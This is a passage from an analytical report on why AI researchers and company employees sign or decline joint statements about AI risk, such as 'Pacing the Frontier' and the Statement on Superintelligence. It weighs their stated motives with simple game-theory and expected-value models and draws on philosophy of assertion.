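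Struckman and Kupiec sorted the motives by the audience that signatories wanted to reach. Those who wanted to reach developers often sympathised with them, and thought each company was rushing because it did not trust the others to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Such cover helps only an executive who already wants to slow down and needs a reason to give the board. Perilli thought that people who believed they were about to build human-level AI would not let a group of researchers stop them. Reiner believed companies had slowed a little, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

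Other signatories hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. He signed to get the attention of people with legal power. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, doubted governments would understand what they heard. Phillip Isola of MIT expected the US government to "probably mess it up", but preferred that to neglect.

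Nearly everyone also wanted the public to understand AI better. This is the easiest purpose to achieve, because it requires only that journalists report the letter and readers get a roughly accurate idea of the problem. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable in new situations, said he would be happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed. But someone who signs to attract attention draws it to everything in the letter. Vardi thought that doomsday "is not upon us", yet his name helped to publicise a letter that raised the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace humanity.

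These findings warrant caution. Only 26% of the people contacted took part, many of them were from MIT, and the text usually attributes a motive to "many" or "several" interviewees without giving a count. The interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves, which protected them from misquotation but also let them remove anything awkward. At least one interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. Most of the interviews were in late April and early May 2023, when the letter had attracted enormous attention and no pause was in sight. By then, someone who had originally hoped for a pause could have misremembered their aim as attracting attention.

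At least one signatory gave the same reason earlier. In an article for the University of California, Irvine, written before mid-April, Murray (2023) quoted the computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who had signed on the first day. Baldi doubted that anyone could implement a pause worldwide, but thought the letter was still useful for raising awareness. His colleague Sameer Singh shared much of the concern but did not sign, because he thought the letter paid too little attention to concrete dangers and workable plans. Vardi also wanted people to deal with present dangers first, but he signed. Singh seems to have judged the letter mainly on how well it described the danger, and Vardi on whether it would alert people to it.

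### The comments on *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could explain themselves in a comment. The plain-text copy from launch day includes all 70 comments posted by then, 65 under a name and five anonymous. The commenters were not a typical sample of the signatories, since 14 of Meta's 62 signatories commented (23%), compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4%). The commenters also knew that their employers could read what they wrote.

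The counts below come from one reading of all 70 comments. Each comment is counted once, under the purpose closest to its main point. Many commenters mention more than one purpose, and another reader would probably classify several comments differently, so small differences between groups mean little.

| Main purpose | Comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Create common knowledge of agreement | 3 | John Schulman, Jeff Klingner |
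| Have a plan before a crisis | 14 | Danny Sawyer, Dawn Song |
| Allow a change that no company will make alone | 21 | Saul Reynolds-Haertle, Leo Gao |
| Inform government or get it to act | 8 | Praneet Rathi, Joseph Krisciunas |
| Express a concern or view without a clear purpose | 24 | Ethan Perez, Max Kaufmann |

Most of these are purposes of the policy the signatories requested, not of their signatures. Six people wrote that they had signed, or were signing, "because" of something, and five of them explained why they favoured the request. Only Schulman said what the signatures themselves would do. Most commenters seem to have treated signing much like voting for a proposal they liked, without asking how one more name would help it succeed.

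Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, put this view most plainly in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), where he wrote that he had signed simply because he agreed with the statement. A signature given for this reason serves its purpose as long as the signatory is sincere and has understood the text. Many of the 24 comments in the last group are similar. Kaufmann, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he was scared by the pace of progress, and his colleague Ali Egal wrote only "Think of all we love". Both told readers how they felt and left others to decide what to do about it.

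Signatures given for the other purposes can fail even if everyone who signs is sincere.

### Showing colleagues that others agree

Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at the companies in China and the United States saw that the others also thought they needed to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared that the world would not negotiate a slowdown in time, and thought that demonstrating broad agreement was "a valuable step". For these two and Schulman, the list of names could help even if no official read it, because employees would learn that others shared their view.

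For this to work, people must recognise the names. An engineer who sees 200 unfamiliar names from her own company learns less than one who finds her manager among them. Some people are better known by a pseudonym. According to thezvi's newsletter, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

The text must also be clear, because signatures create common knowledge only of what all the signatories accepted. Klingner hoped for a shared belief that "we need to slow this down", but the statement says only that society may need the option. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed it while writing that he did not believe the pace of development was dangerous yet. Someone who sees a colleague's name on the list can infer that the colleague wants the tools for a slowdown, but can't count on him or her to support one at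 the next meeting.

Klingner also set a condition that was too broad for this list to meet. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all American companies, accounted for 98% of the signatories on launch day. An engineer in Beijing could learn from the list what many Americans in her field thought, but it gave those Americans almost no information about her and her colleagues.

### Having a plan before a crisis

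Some signatories wanted a plan but had doubts about ever using it. Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, believed that pacing AI development would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted anyone who attempted it to have researched and planned it first. Song, Meta's vice-president for AI research, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, but argued that nobody could invent it safely in the middle of a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that a rushed mechanism would put control of AI in a few hands.

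Their reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that a slowdown becomes necessary, and b the amount by which a planned slowdown would be better than an improvised one. Preparing costs c. There is also a chance q that, once the tools exist, a government uses them when it should not, which would do harm h. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × b > c + q × h

Suppose b is 100, c is 2, q is 5% and h is 40. The right-hand side is then 4, so preparing is worthwhile for someone who puts p at 10% but not for someone who puts it at 3%. If careful design reduced q to 1%, the right-hand side would fall to 2.4 and both could support the plan. Song's comment is largely about reducing q. She wanted any framework to rest on measurements of risk, not arbitrary thresholds, and she wanted great caution and broad international consensus about whether to use it at all.

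Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, put p much higher than Song seems to. He thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban, in the near future. Although he and Song disagreed about p, they could sign the same request because they agreed that the inequality held.

The signatures can serve this purpose only if somebody starts work earlier than they otherwise would have, and if developing the tools takes longer than a crisis would allow. The second condition is plausible, since governments would have to agree on what to measure and how to check each other's compliance. The first depends mostly on the US government, which the signatories asked to support the effort. But Schulman wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved, and in that case the signatures could have an effect through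 the companies alone.

### A change that no company will make alone

Among commenters whose purpose was clear, the largest group wanted collective change. Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that companies briefly paid attention to safety and then returned to the race.

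Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma in a headline, meaning that each company does better by racing whatever the others do. Reynolds-Haertle's words also fit an assurance game, in which each company would rather slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Which game the companies are in affects what signatures can achieve. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of two companies, with higher numbers being better.

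| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 1 | 1 |

Let r be the probability that the other company slows down. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is 1 + 3r for slowing down and 2 + r for racing, so slowing down is better when r is above 50%. A long list of signatures from the other company might raise r from 40% to 60%, which would make slowing down the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 1 + 2r for slowing down and 2 + 2r for racing, so racing is better by one point whatever r is. Signatures can then help only by persuading someone else, such as a government, to change the payoffs with penalties or binding limits.

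Employees may also want something different from their executives. Most of the engineers at both companies could prefer that everyone slow down, while the executives, who answer to investors, would still rather win. An employee's signature shows what that employee prefers. A statement is better evidence about the company when the chief executive signs it too, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic did, though even he did not promise to slow down if others did.

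Those who stay out can also defeat the purpose of a joint statement. thezvi found only one company conspicuously missing from the list, Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Several commenters were more concerned about China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore supported developing the tools but did not want the United States to slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google, however, wrote that China had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety.

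O'Callahan argued that controlling AI is as much in the Chinese government's interest as in anyone's, and that the two sides would need ways to verify each other's conduct. He added that the leading Chinese companies currently publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. This is a weaker safeguard than he suggests, because published weights show only what a company has chosen to release, and a slowdown would also have to cover the models it is still training or using internally. The verification he calls for addresses this problem better.

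Companies in the same country face a legal obstacle too. Stephanie Chan of Google said antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, are one of the things hampering coordination. Geoff Penington of OpenAI made the same point when he announced on social media that he had signed. On this view, even companies that trust each other may need the government's permission before agreeing to slow down.

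### Informing government

Rathi, an Anthropic employee, supported the statement as an "effort to get more government attention". Krisciunas, at OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted. He opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and was wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology. But he thought governments needed to understand what was coming. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians seemed to suspect that AI companies' claims were marketing, and did not realise that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would be advancing itself beyond their control in two years or four.

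A signature serves this purpose only if the reader treats the signatories as experts and believes that whether they sign depends on what they know. Suppose an official thinks that 40% of employees would sign if they really feared losing control of AI, and that 40% would also sign if they only wanted their products to sound powerful. A signature then gives her no evidence of which motive is behind it. If she lowers the second figure to 10%, each signature is four times as likely under real fear as under marketing, and she should take it more seriously. She should not treat a thousand signatures as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, though, because colleagues influence one another and share information and incentives.

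O'Callahan wrote that he believed the other signatories he knew were sincere. A suspicious official would give this little weight, since O'Callahan signed too. The reluctant comments are probably more persuasive, because a company trying to advertise its products or secure favourable rules would hardly ask Krisciunas to warn against regulatory capture, or Song to warn that a badly designed pacing system could do harm.

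Two readers who commented on thezvi's article disagreed about how officials respond. One, who said they occasionally speak to policymakers, found such statements very useful. This reader said that policymakers know they can't tell which issues matter, and that credible public signals give them political cover to act. Reiner said something similar about companies in 2023. The other reader thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return, but expected little effect on Washington. This reader compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence. Neither reader gave much evidence, but political cover can help only officials who already want to act or are still undecided.

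Officials also had other lists of experts to consider. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter dated 24 July, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, defended models with published weights. OpenAI signed it later. The two texts do not contradict each other, since someone can favour open models and also want the means to slow down frontier research. But an official who simply deferred to the people who build AI would have received different requests from them in the same week.

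### Signing and commenting at the same time

A comment field lets people sign a joint statement and give their own views at the same time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, used his comment only to link to a March 2026 essay setting out his views on restraining AI development. His signature counts towards the total like any other, and readers can find out exactly what he thinks from the essay. He could share his arguments without persuading the drafters to include them or the other signatories to accept them.

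Others used their comments to limit what they had agreed to. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people would need much more clarity about what pacing meant. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Brandon Houghton, also at OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems out of sight. Chan said she had signed in a personal capacity. These comments make it harder to claim that the signatories supported a particular version of the request.

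The organisers decide which comments readers see first. The *Pacing the Frontier* site displays five directly under the statement, from Schulman, Song, Chan, Laura Weidinger (Google) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist), and shortens the longer ones. The visible part of Song's comment covers AI's rapid progress and its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Readers must click "Show more" to see her warning that pacing could do more harm than good.

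## Deciding whether to sign a text you partly disagree with

A signatory can explain a disagreement in a comment or footnote, but she first has to decide whether to sign. That decision depends largely on what she disagrees with. The text may claim more than she believes, ask for less than she thinks necessary, or contain one clause she would remove. Or she may want what the text requests, but for reasons it doesn't mention. AI experts have faced all of these situations, and several have explained publicly what they did.

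### A text that claims more than the signatory believes

Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 extinction statement, but on 1 June, two days after it appeared, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Headlines in the New York Times and on the BBC saying that experts were warning of extinction had surprised him.

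He traced his mistake to a talk he had given at a security conference some weeks earlier. In it, he argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance, and he listed AI alongside synthetic biology and nuclear weapons. With that list in mind, he read the statement as a call to spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar".

"Extinction" is the fifth word of the sentence, so the drafters hardly hid it, but the grammar makes it easy to pass over. The sentence asserts that mitigating a certain risk should be a priority, and it presupposes that the risk exists. Even someone who wrote that mitigating the risk of extinction should *not* be a priority would be conceding that there was one. A reader who is thinking about priorities can agree with the assertion without examining what it presupposes.

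The statement gives no probability, so a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because even a risk that small might deserve priority when everyone's life is at stake. Schneier concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements, rather than defending his signature this way. He quoted with approval three researchers, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who wanted more weight given to the harm AI was already doing.

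In 2025 he endorsed a much more alarming text, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. This time he used his own words. According to MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he called it a sober and readable book on "the very real risks of AI", and wrote that both sceptics and believers needed to understand its arguments. He did not say whether he was a sceptic or a believer. His endorsement is consistent with both what he wrote in 2023 and a change of mind, so it is poor evidence for either.

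An expert can write an endorsement that supports a text without agreeing with it, but the publisher decides how much of the endorsement to print. One page of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries Schneier's endorsement in full. Another page carries only the first sentence, which leaves out his reference to sceptics and believers. That page also shortens the endorsement by Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security. It keeps her sentence on how serious the issue is but omits the next one, which told readers they did not have to agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions.

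Anyone who saw only the shortened versions would find two unqualified recommendations of a book whose title is a prediction, even though both quotations are accurate and publishers often shorten praise. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, opened his endorsement by saying he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. An editor could still cut his doubt, because the praise follows in separate sentences. An endorser who wants to prevent this can put the reservation in the same sentence as the praise.

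### A text that asks for too little

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, and explained why in TIME a week after its date. He accepted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He estimated that learning to build one safely could take at least thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces, and wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

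Yudkowsky considered the moratorium an improvement, but he did not sign the letter because he was more concerned with what the public would conclude from it. Friends had told him that people who heard about the danger for the first time often replied that perhaps nobody should build such systems. He thought these people deserved to hear how bad the situation was, and should "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". The signatories had not promised that it would, but when experts describe a danger and request a remedy, readers tend to assume the experts think the remedy is adequate.

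Soares, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views, did sign the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. According to thezvi, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences. His decision is consistent with Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the call for a six-month pause, because the statement's prohibition has no expiry date and is close to what both men want. Yudkowsky thought a pause of thirty years was necessary, and readers who believed six months was enough would have less reason to support anything longer.

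Yudkowsky could have both signed the letter and published his article, as Dario Amodei did three years later with *Pacing the Frontier* and his own essay. But Amodei's essay asked for more of the kind of measure he had signed for, while Yudkowsky would have had to tell TIME's readers that he had just signed a letter calling for a measure he expected would not stop everyone from dying.

Writing the article by himself, with control over every word, did not prevent misunderstanding either. Within two days of publication he had added two notes to it. Critics had accused him of calling for violence, and some people believed he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join a treaty, a policy he rejected. He had written that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. By this he meant that they should destroy a dangerous data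 centre even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### A text with one wrong clause

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked people to sign it in a forum post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). One commenter, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, replied that they would happily sign this one if scientific consensus were the only condition. Years of living in California, where voters decide many questions by referendum, had made them doubt that direct democracy was a good way to make decisions, and they gave Brexit as another example. They did not want a critical decision to depend on polls or a vote.

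The objection doesn't affect what should happen now, because neither condition has been met and both sides want a prohibition. Suppose that scientists reach a consensus in 2045 and the public is persuaded in 2055. The signatories would keep the prohibition until 2055 and the commenter would lift it in 2045, so they would disagree for ten years. If the public were persuaded first, the two sides would never disagree.

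The commenter cared about those ten years because they thought the world would be much worse off if governments had always waited for public support. They gave smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded petrol as examples of things that many people had opposed and that had turned out well. Another participant answered that humanity could have a collective say without a referendum. The commenter agreed that the text did not require one but thought a referendum was the most likely way to find out what people wanted.

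These examples partly favour the commenter, because people accepted seatbelts after using them, whereas the public would have to support superintelligence before anyone had built it and shown what it could do. They also partly favour the signatories. A country could repeal a seatbelt law it regretted, but people might be unable to undo a mistake with superintelligence, which strengthens their claim to a say beforehand.

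The commenter could have signed and published this objection separately, and few readers would have misunderstood their view of current policy. But signing would also have supported the principle that the public must consent before developers go ahead, which the commenter rejected. Someone who saw requiring public support as a sensible precaution, or as a concession needed to build a broad coalition, could more easily accept the clause.

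### Agreement for other reasons

Signatories can also agree on a request but want it for different reasons. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, is an extreme case from the 2023 interviews. The public comments on *Pacing the Frontier* contain milder ones. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as viemccoy, who hopes for a future in which many artificial superintelligences coexist with people. This person opposes stopping and promised followers to fight against a permanent pause, but signed because coordination now might prevent rare disasters and keep AI from settling into a single dangerous or dreary form.

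Xerxes, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, signed because researchers can test whether a system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI, instead of leaving it to whichever company or country would accept the most risk.

All three can support building the tools for a slowdown, but they would probably disagree once the tools existed. Xerxes would want the option of a slowdown until the missing tests were available, viemccoy would object sooner, and Wolfe's answer would depend on what voters and their representatives chose. These differences don't make their signatures insincere, because the statement calls only for the tools, and none of their comments contradicts the stated reason for wanting them.

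### Why Dean Ball opposed one statement and signed another

Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. In October 2025, according to thezvi, he called the Statement on Superintelligence counterproductive and silly. Nine months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Ball gave his reasons for opposing the first statement in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted later in 2025. A ban would need a law defining superintelligence, and Ball expected any definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up AI research and reasoned about law better than any human, and he guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without threatening anyone's survival. He also argued that speculation alone could not show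 whether superintelligence was safe. Researchers would have to build much of it under controlled conditions, and under a ban only a specially approved group could do so. That group would then have a monopoly, perhaps worldwide, which he thought might be dangerous too. He also doubted that countries would agree to a ban.

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society won't accept, and companies would have to show independent experts that a system was unlikely to cause them, as drug companies do with medicines. Ball feared that industries facing competition from AI would use such a system to block it. He also observed that this was a licensing system, not a ban. That distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to sign, because the most prominent advocate of a "prohibition" was defending something many people would not call one,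 so a careful reader could not be sure what the signatories were asking for.

Ball also surprised people by writing, in a remark thezvi reprinted, that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said only "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he did not see how research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. But the remark makes sense if one reads "never" as an expression of values, like an early call to abolish slavery, and "until" as a rough draft of a regulation, under which someone would have to run the tests, judge the results and decide who could build what.

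The statement refers to a scientific consensus, not to proof, but Ball was not alone in paraphrasing it in terms of proof. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter used the words "proven safe and controllable" when it described the poll released with the statement.

The table sets his four objections against both texts.

| Ball's objection in 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
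|---|---|---|
| A law would have to define superintelligence and would ban useful systems | Applies | Does not apply yet, though a later speed limit would need a measure of speed |
| Researchers must build a system to learn whether it is safe | Applies | Does not apply, since research continues |
| An approved group would have a monopoly | Applies | Could apply later, depending on who controls the tools |
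| Countries will not agree | Applies | Signatories ask for work on this problem |

The difference between the texts is enough to explain why Ball opposed one and signed the other. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that people needed a plan for how to do it, and that failing to make one "would be negligent". Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that he later added that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, which is far less than a prohibition. He had also told Tegmark in the debate that lawsuits after the event could not deal with the very worst outcomes, and that these were a classic case for other kinds of public policy, so he already accepted that government should prepare for rare disasters.

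In June 2026 Ball told a reporter that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures, which would help shape the company's policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had helped word *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company was unlikely to mind his signature. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, shortly before the statement appeared. These events may also have made him more willing to sign, but none of his published arguments required him to refuse.

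### Callard's objection to petitions

The philosopher Agnes Callard would advise an expert against signing even a text that the expert completely agreed with. In 2019 she refused to sign a petition that opposed excluding philosophers from events over their views on sex and gender, and explained in the New York Times that she signs no petitions at all. The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019) quotes her definition of a petition as a text that states a position, argues for it and then lists people who endorse it, in order to persuade readers by the number and standing of the names. Callard thinks that philosophers should persuade only by argument, because the popularity of a view does not show that it is true.

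She considered the reply that experts deserve more weight than other people, but thought it applied only to individual experts. A person can question a single expert and learn something. In a passage quoted by UO Matters (2019), she compared facing an "arsenal of experts" to facing a firing squad.

Callard's Chicago colleague Jerry Coyne, a biologist who agreed with the petition, thought she was wrong. In *Philosopher* (2019), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he replied that petitions often do contain arguments, and that it matters how many people hold a view and how much they know. A reader of UO Matters answered that philosophers sign petitions to draw attention to an argument. The Outline, an online magazine, published the opposite complaint to Callard's, that petitions are not political enough, because signers request some action but usually have no power to back up the request.

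Coyne's point about arguments can't be used to defend the extinction statement, which contains none. The statement is a claim followed by names, which is exactly what Callard dislikes. Its best defence is that the names give legislators information that arguments can't. A philosopher has the training to judge a colleague's argument, but a legislator usually has neither the training nor the time to judge one about AI, so it is useful for her to know whether the people who have both are worried. Callard was also writing about how philosophers treat one another, and they don't have to reach a decision by a deadline.

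Her remark about questioning one expert at a time is harder to answer, especially when people sign texts they only partly accept. A legislator who telephoned Schneier in May 2023 would have quickly learned that he did not expect extinction, which she could not tell from his name on the list. An expert who is unsure about signing can therefore imagine that call and ask herself whether she would defend the text's main sentence without first explaining that she meant something else.

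### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges and citizens often agree on what to do in a particular case although they disagree about the underlying principles. People may want to protect an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day yield a medicine. If they had to settle which reason was right, they might never protect it. Sunstein argued that people can live together and respect one another by leaving the deepest questions open, and that the losing side in any one case then does not have to give up its most basic convictions.

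Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Some researchers worked on present harms, such as discrimination, while others worried about much more powerful future systems, and the two groups often treated each other as rivals. Stix and Maas proposed that they cooperate on policies both had reason to want, while keeping their separate views about what mattered most. For example, both might support independent testing of new models, one group to find bias and the other to find dangerous abilities.

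This is a good defence of viemccoy, Xerxes and Wolfe, who agreed on the next step for different reasons. It also supports Ball, who could back a plan for a slowdown without accepting anyone else's estimate of the danger. It is a much weaker defence of Schneier, who agreed with the priority but did not believe the description of the risk in the sentence he signed.

Sunstein also discussed the reverse situation, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. People drafting a constitution can all support freedom of speech without deciding which speech it protects. According to thezvi, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement on Superintelligence similarly. He thought people could first show that they shared a value and work out the policy afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, made before anyone had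 defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice.

People who agree to a principle in a constitution expect courts to decide later what it means, but no court will interpret the Statement on Superintelligence. In the comments on Tegmark's post, one person who appears to work at OpenAI refused to sign because they expected lawmakers to turn vague wording into bad law and drive AI development into secrecy. Another replied that the text did not mention laws, and that in 1975 scientists had held to a moratorium on some genetic experiments without a law. Both readings are possible, so a person who signs should be prepared to see others use her name to support the one she likes least.

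### Publishing a claim one does not believe

Scientists often put their names to claims they have doubts about, and some philosophers think they are right to. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright defend the practice in their 2021 paper, *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Philosophers commonly hold that people should assert only what is true, what they have good reason to believe, or what they do believe. Dang and Bright argue that successful science has violated these standards and could not have succeeded so well otherwise. Their example is William Henry Bragg, a physicist who argued around 1910 that X-rays were made of particles.

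A scientist might have good reason to publish a conclusion she doesn't believe. For example, a researcher runs a careful experiment that suggests a drug works, but she knows of five earlier trials that found no effect, so on balance she thinks it probably doesn't. If she could publish only conclusions she believed, she would withhold the result, and the next person to review the evidence would have five trials instead of six. Her colleagues are better off if she publishes what her experiment supports.

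In *Rational endorsement* (2018), Will Fleisher describes an attitude that researchers often have towards their own theories, which he calls endorsement. A researcher who endorses a theory is committed to developing and defending it, but need not believe it is true. (Elsewhere in this report, "endorsement" means public support for a text.) A field makes more progress if some people pursue unlikely ideas, so a researcher can have good reason to champion a theory she thinks is unlikely to be true. In *Endorsement and assertion* (2021), he argues that researchers may therefore assert theories to one another that they endorse but don't believe. When a physicist at a conference says that dark matter is made of a certain particle, her audience understands that she is advocating a theory.

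These defences depend on the audience. Other scientists know that one paper rarely settles a question, and they can publish a reply. A newspaper reader who sees that hundreds of experts warn of extinction will assume they believe the warning. If some of them were only advancing an idea that deserved discussion, the reader has learned something false. A correction is also unlikely to reach that reader. Schneier published his on his own blog, after the New York Times and the BBC had run their headlines.

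Public warnings also lack the division of labour that justifies endorsing an unlikely theory in research because a field needs someone to develop it. Nobody needs to sign a warning she thinks is false, since signatures are useful mainly as evidence of what the signatories believe. If readers learned that experts routinely signed for other reasons, they would have to discount every name, including those of signatories who believed the warning.

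The defences apply better to long documents written for specialists, such as the September 2026 paper on automated AI research, which discusses what would follow from an intelligence explosion without asserting that one would occur. They also apply to minor sentences in a letter. Most people realise that a text with a thousand signatories is a compromise and that few signatories would have chosen every phrase, but they expect each one to accept its main claim and main request. A useful test is to write down the headline a journalist would give the story. An expert who could accept that headline can usually tolerate a clumsy sentence in the letter.

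By this test, Schneier should not have signed. The commenter who disliked the condition on public support could have signed, because a typical headline would have been about a call to ban superintelligence, and the commenter wanted a ban. Yudkowsky's case is closer. The headline "Experts call for six-month pause" contained nothing he thought false, but it would have suggested to readers that six months might be enough.

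### How much misreading is too much

An expert can make this judgement more explicit with a simple calculation. Say that her signature does 3 units of good if readers take it as she intends and 6 units of harm if they misread it, and let q be the chance that they misread it. The expected value of signing is

3 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 3 − 9q

This is positive only when q is below one third. More generally, if the benefit is b and the harm is c, signing is worthwhile when q is below b / (b + c). The numbers are invented to illustrate how the answer changes with the circumstances.

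| Circumstances | Signing pays when q is below |
|---|---|
| Benefit 3, harm 6 | 33% |
| Benefit 3, harm 12, for example because officials would act on the misreading | 20% |
| Benefit 1, harm 6, for example because thousands have already signed | 14% |
| Benefit 3, harm 6, but she could write an article worth 1 instead | 22% |

The last row assumes that she will either sign or write the article, but not both. If she can do both, the article may also make her signature safer. With q at 40%, signing has an expected value of −0.6. If a published note lowered q to 25%, the value would rise to 0.75. But the note has to reach the people who would otherwise misread her, and a comment that they must click to open may hardly change q. The article itself could also be misread, as Yudkowsky's experience shows.

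Estimating q is the hardest part, and experts may not be able to do it well. Schneier would probably have put it close to zero, because he did not notice that his own reading was unusual. Before signing, he could have asked a friend outside the field what the sentence meant. The word "misread" is also unfair to the public in his case. Journalists correctly reported that the signatories were warning of extinction, and Schneier was the one who had misread the sentence. If ordinary readers understand a text correctly and an expert disagrees with it, a footnote about her intentions will not make the text match her views.

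The model also leaves out people who do not sign. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but he was glad at the time that it existed. By 2025 he thought this had been a mistake. He wrote on thezvi that the letter had weakened the better statement on extinction, and that for years opponents had used it to claim that anyone worried about AI must have wanted the pause. That effect would be hard to measure, but if he is right, the letter's signatories made things harder for people who had not signed it.

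Finally, the model does not account for sincerity. If the benefit were 30 instead of 3, signing would be worthwhile by this calculation for any q below 83%, even though most readers might then believe something the signatory thinks is false. Readers consult the list to find out what experts believe, and they did not agree to let her decide which false beliefs would be good for them, though some people would accept misleading them for an important enough cause. She can avoid the problem by first asking whether she believes the main claim as an ordinary reader would understand it. If she doesn't, she should not sign, however large the benefit. If she does, the calculation can help her decide how much to worry about the rest of the text.

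## Saying whom you speak for

An expert who signs a statement usually has to give her job title and employer as well as her name. She may give them only to identify herself. But a reader who sees "Chief Scientist" beside a company's name may conclude that the company agrees with her, and a journalist who sees a thousand such entries may write that AI researchers want a new law. Whether these conclusions are fair depends on who, if anyone, authorized her to speak for others.

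### Spokespeople and self-appointed representatives

In *Group Assertion* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two ways a group can make a claim. Its members can coordinate their actions to convey one message, or a spokesperson can make the claim on the group's behalf if she has authority to speak on that subject and is speaking in her role.

A hospital's press officer meets both conditions when she announces that the emergency department will close on Friday. The hospital has made that claim, even if most of its nurses have not heard the news and the press officer thinks the closure is a mistake. If she tells friends at dinner that it is a mistake, the hospital has claimed nothing, because she is not speaking in her role. If she used a press conference to announce the hospital's position on nuclear power, she would be speaking in her role but on a subject her managers had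 not assigned to her.

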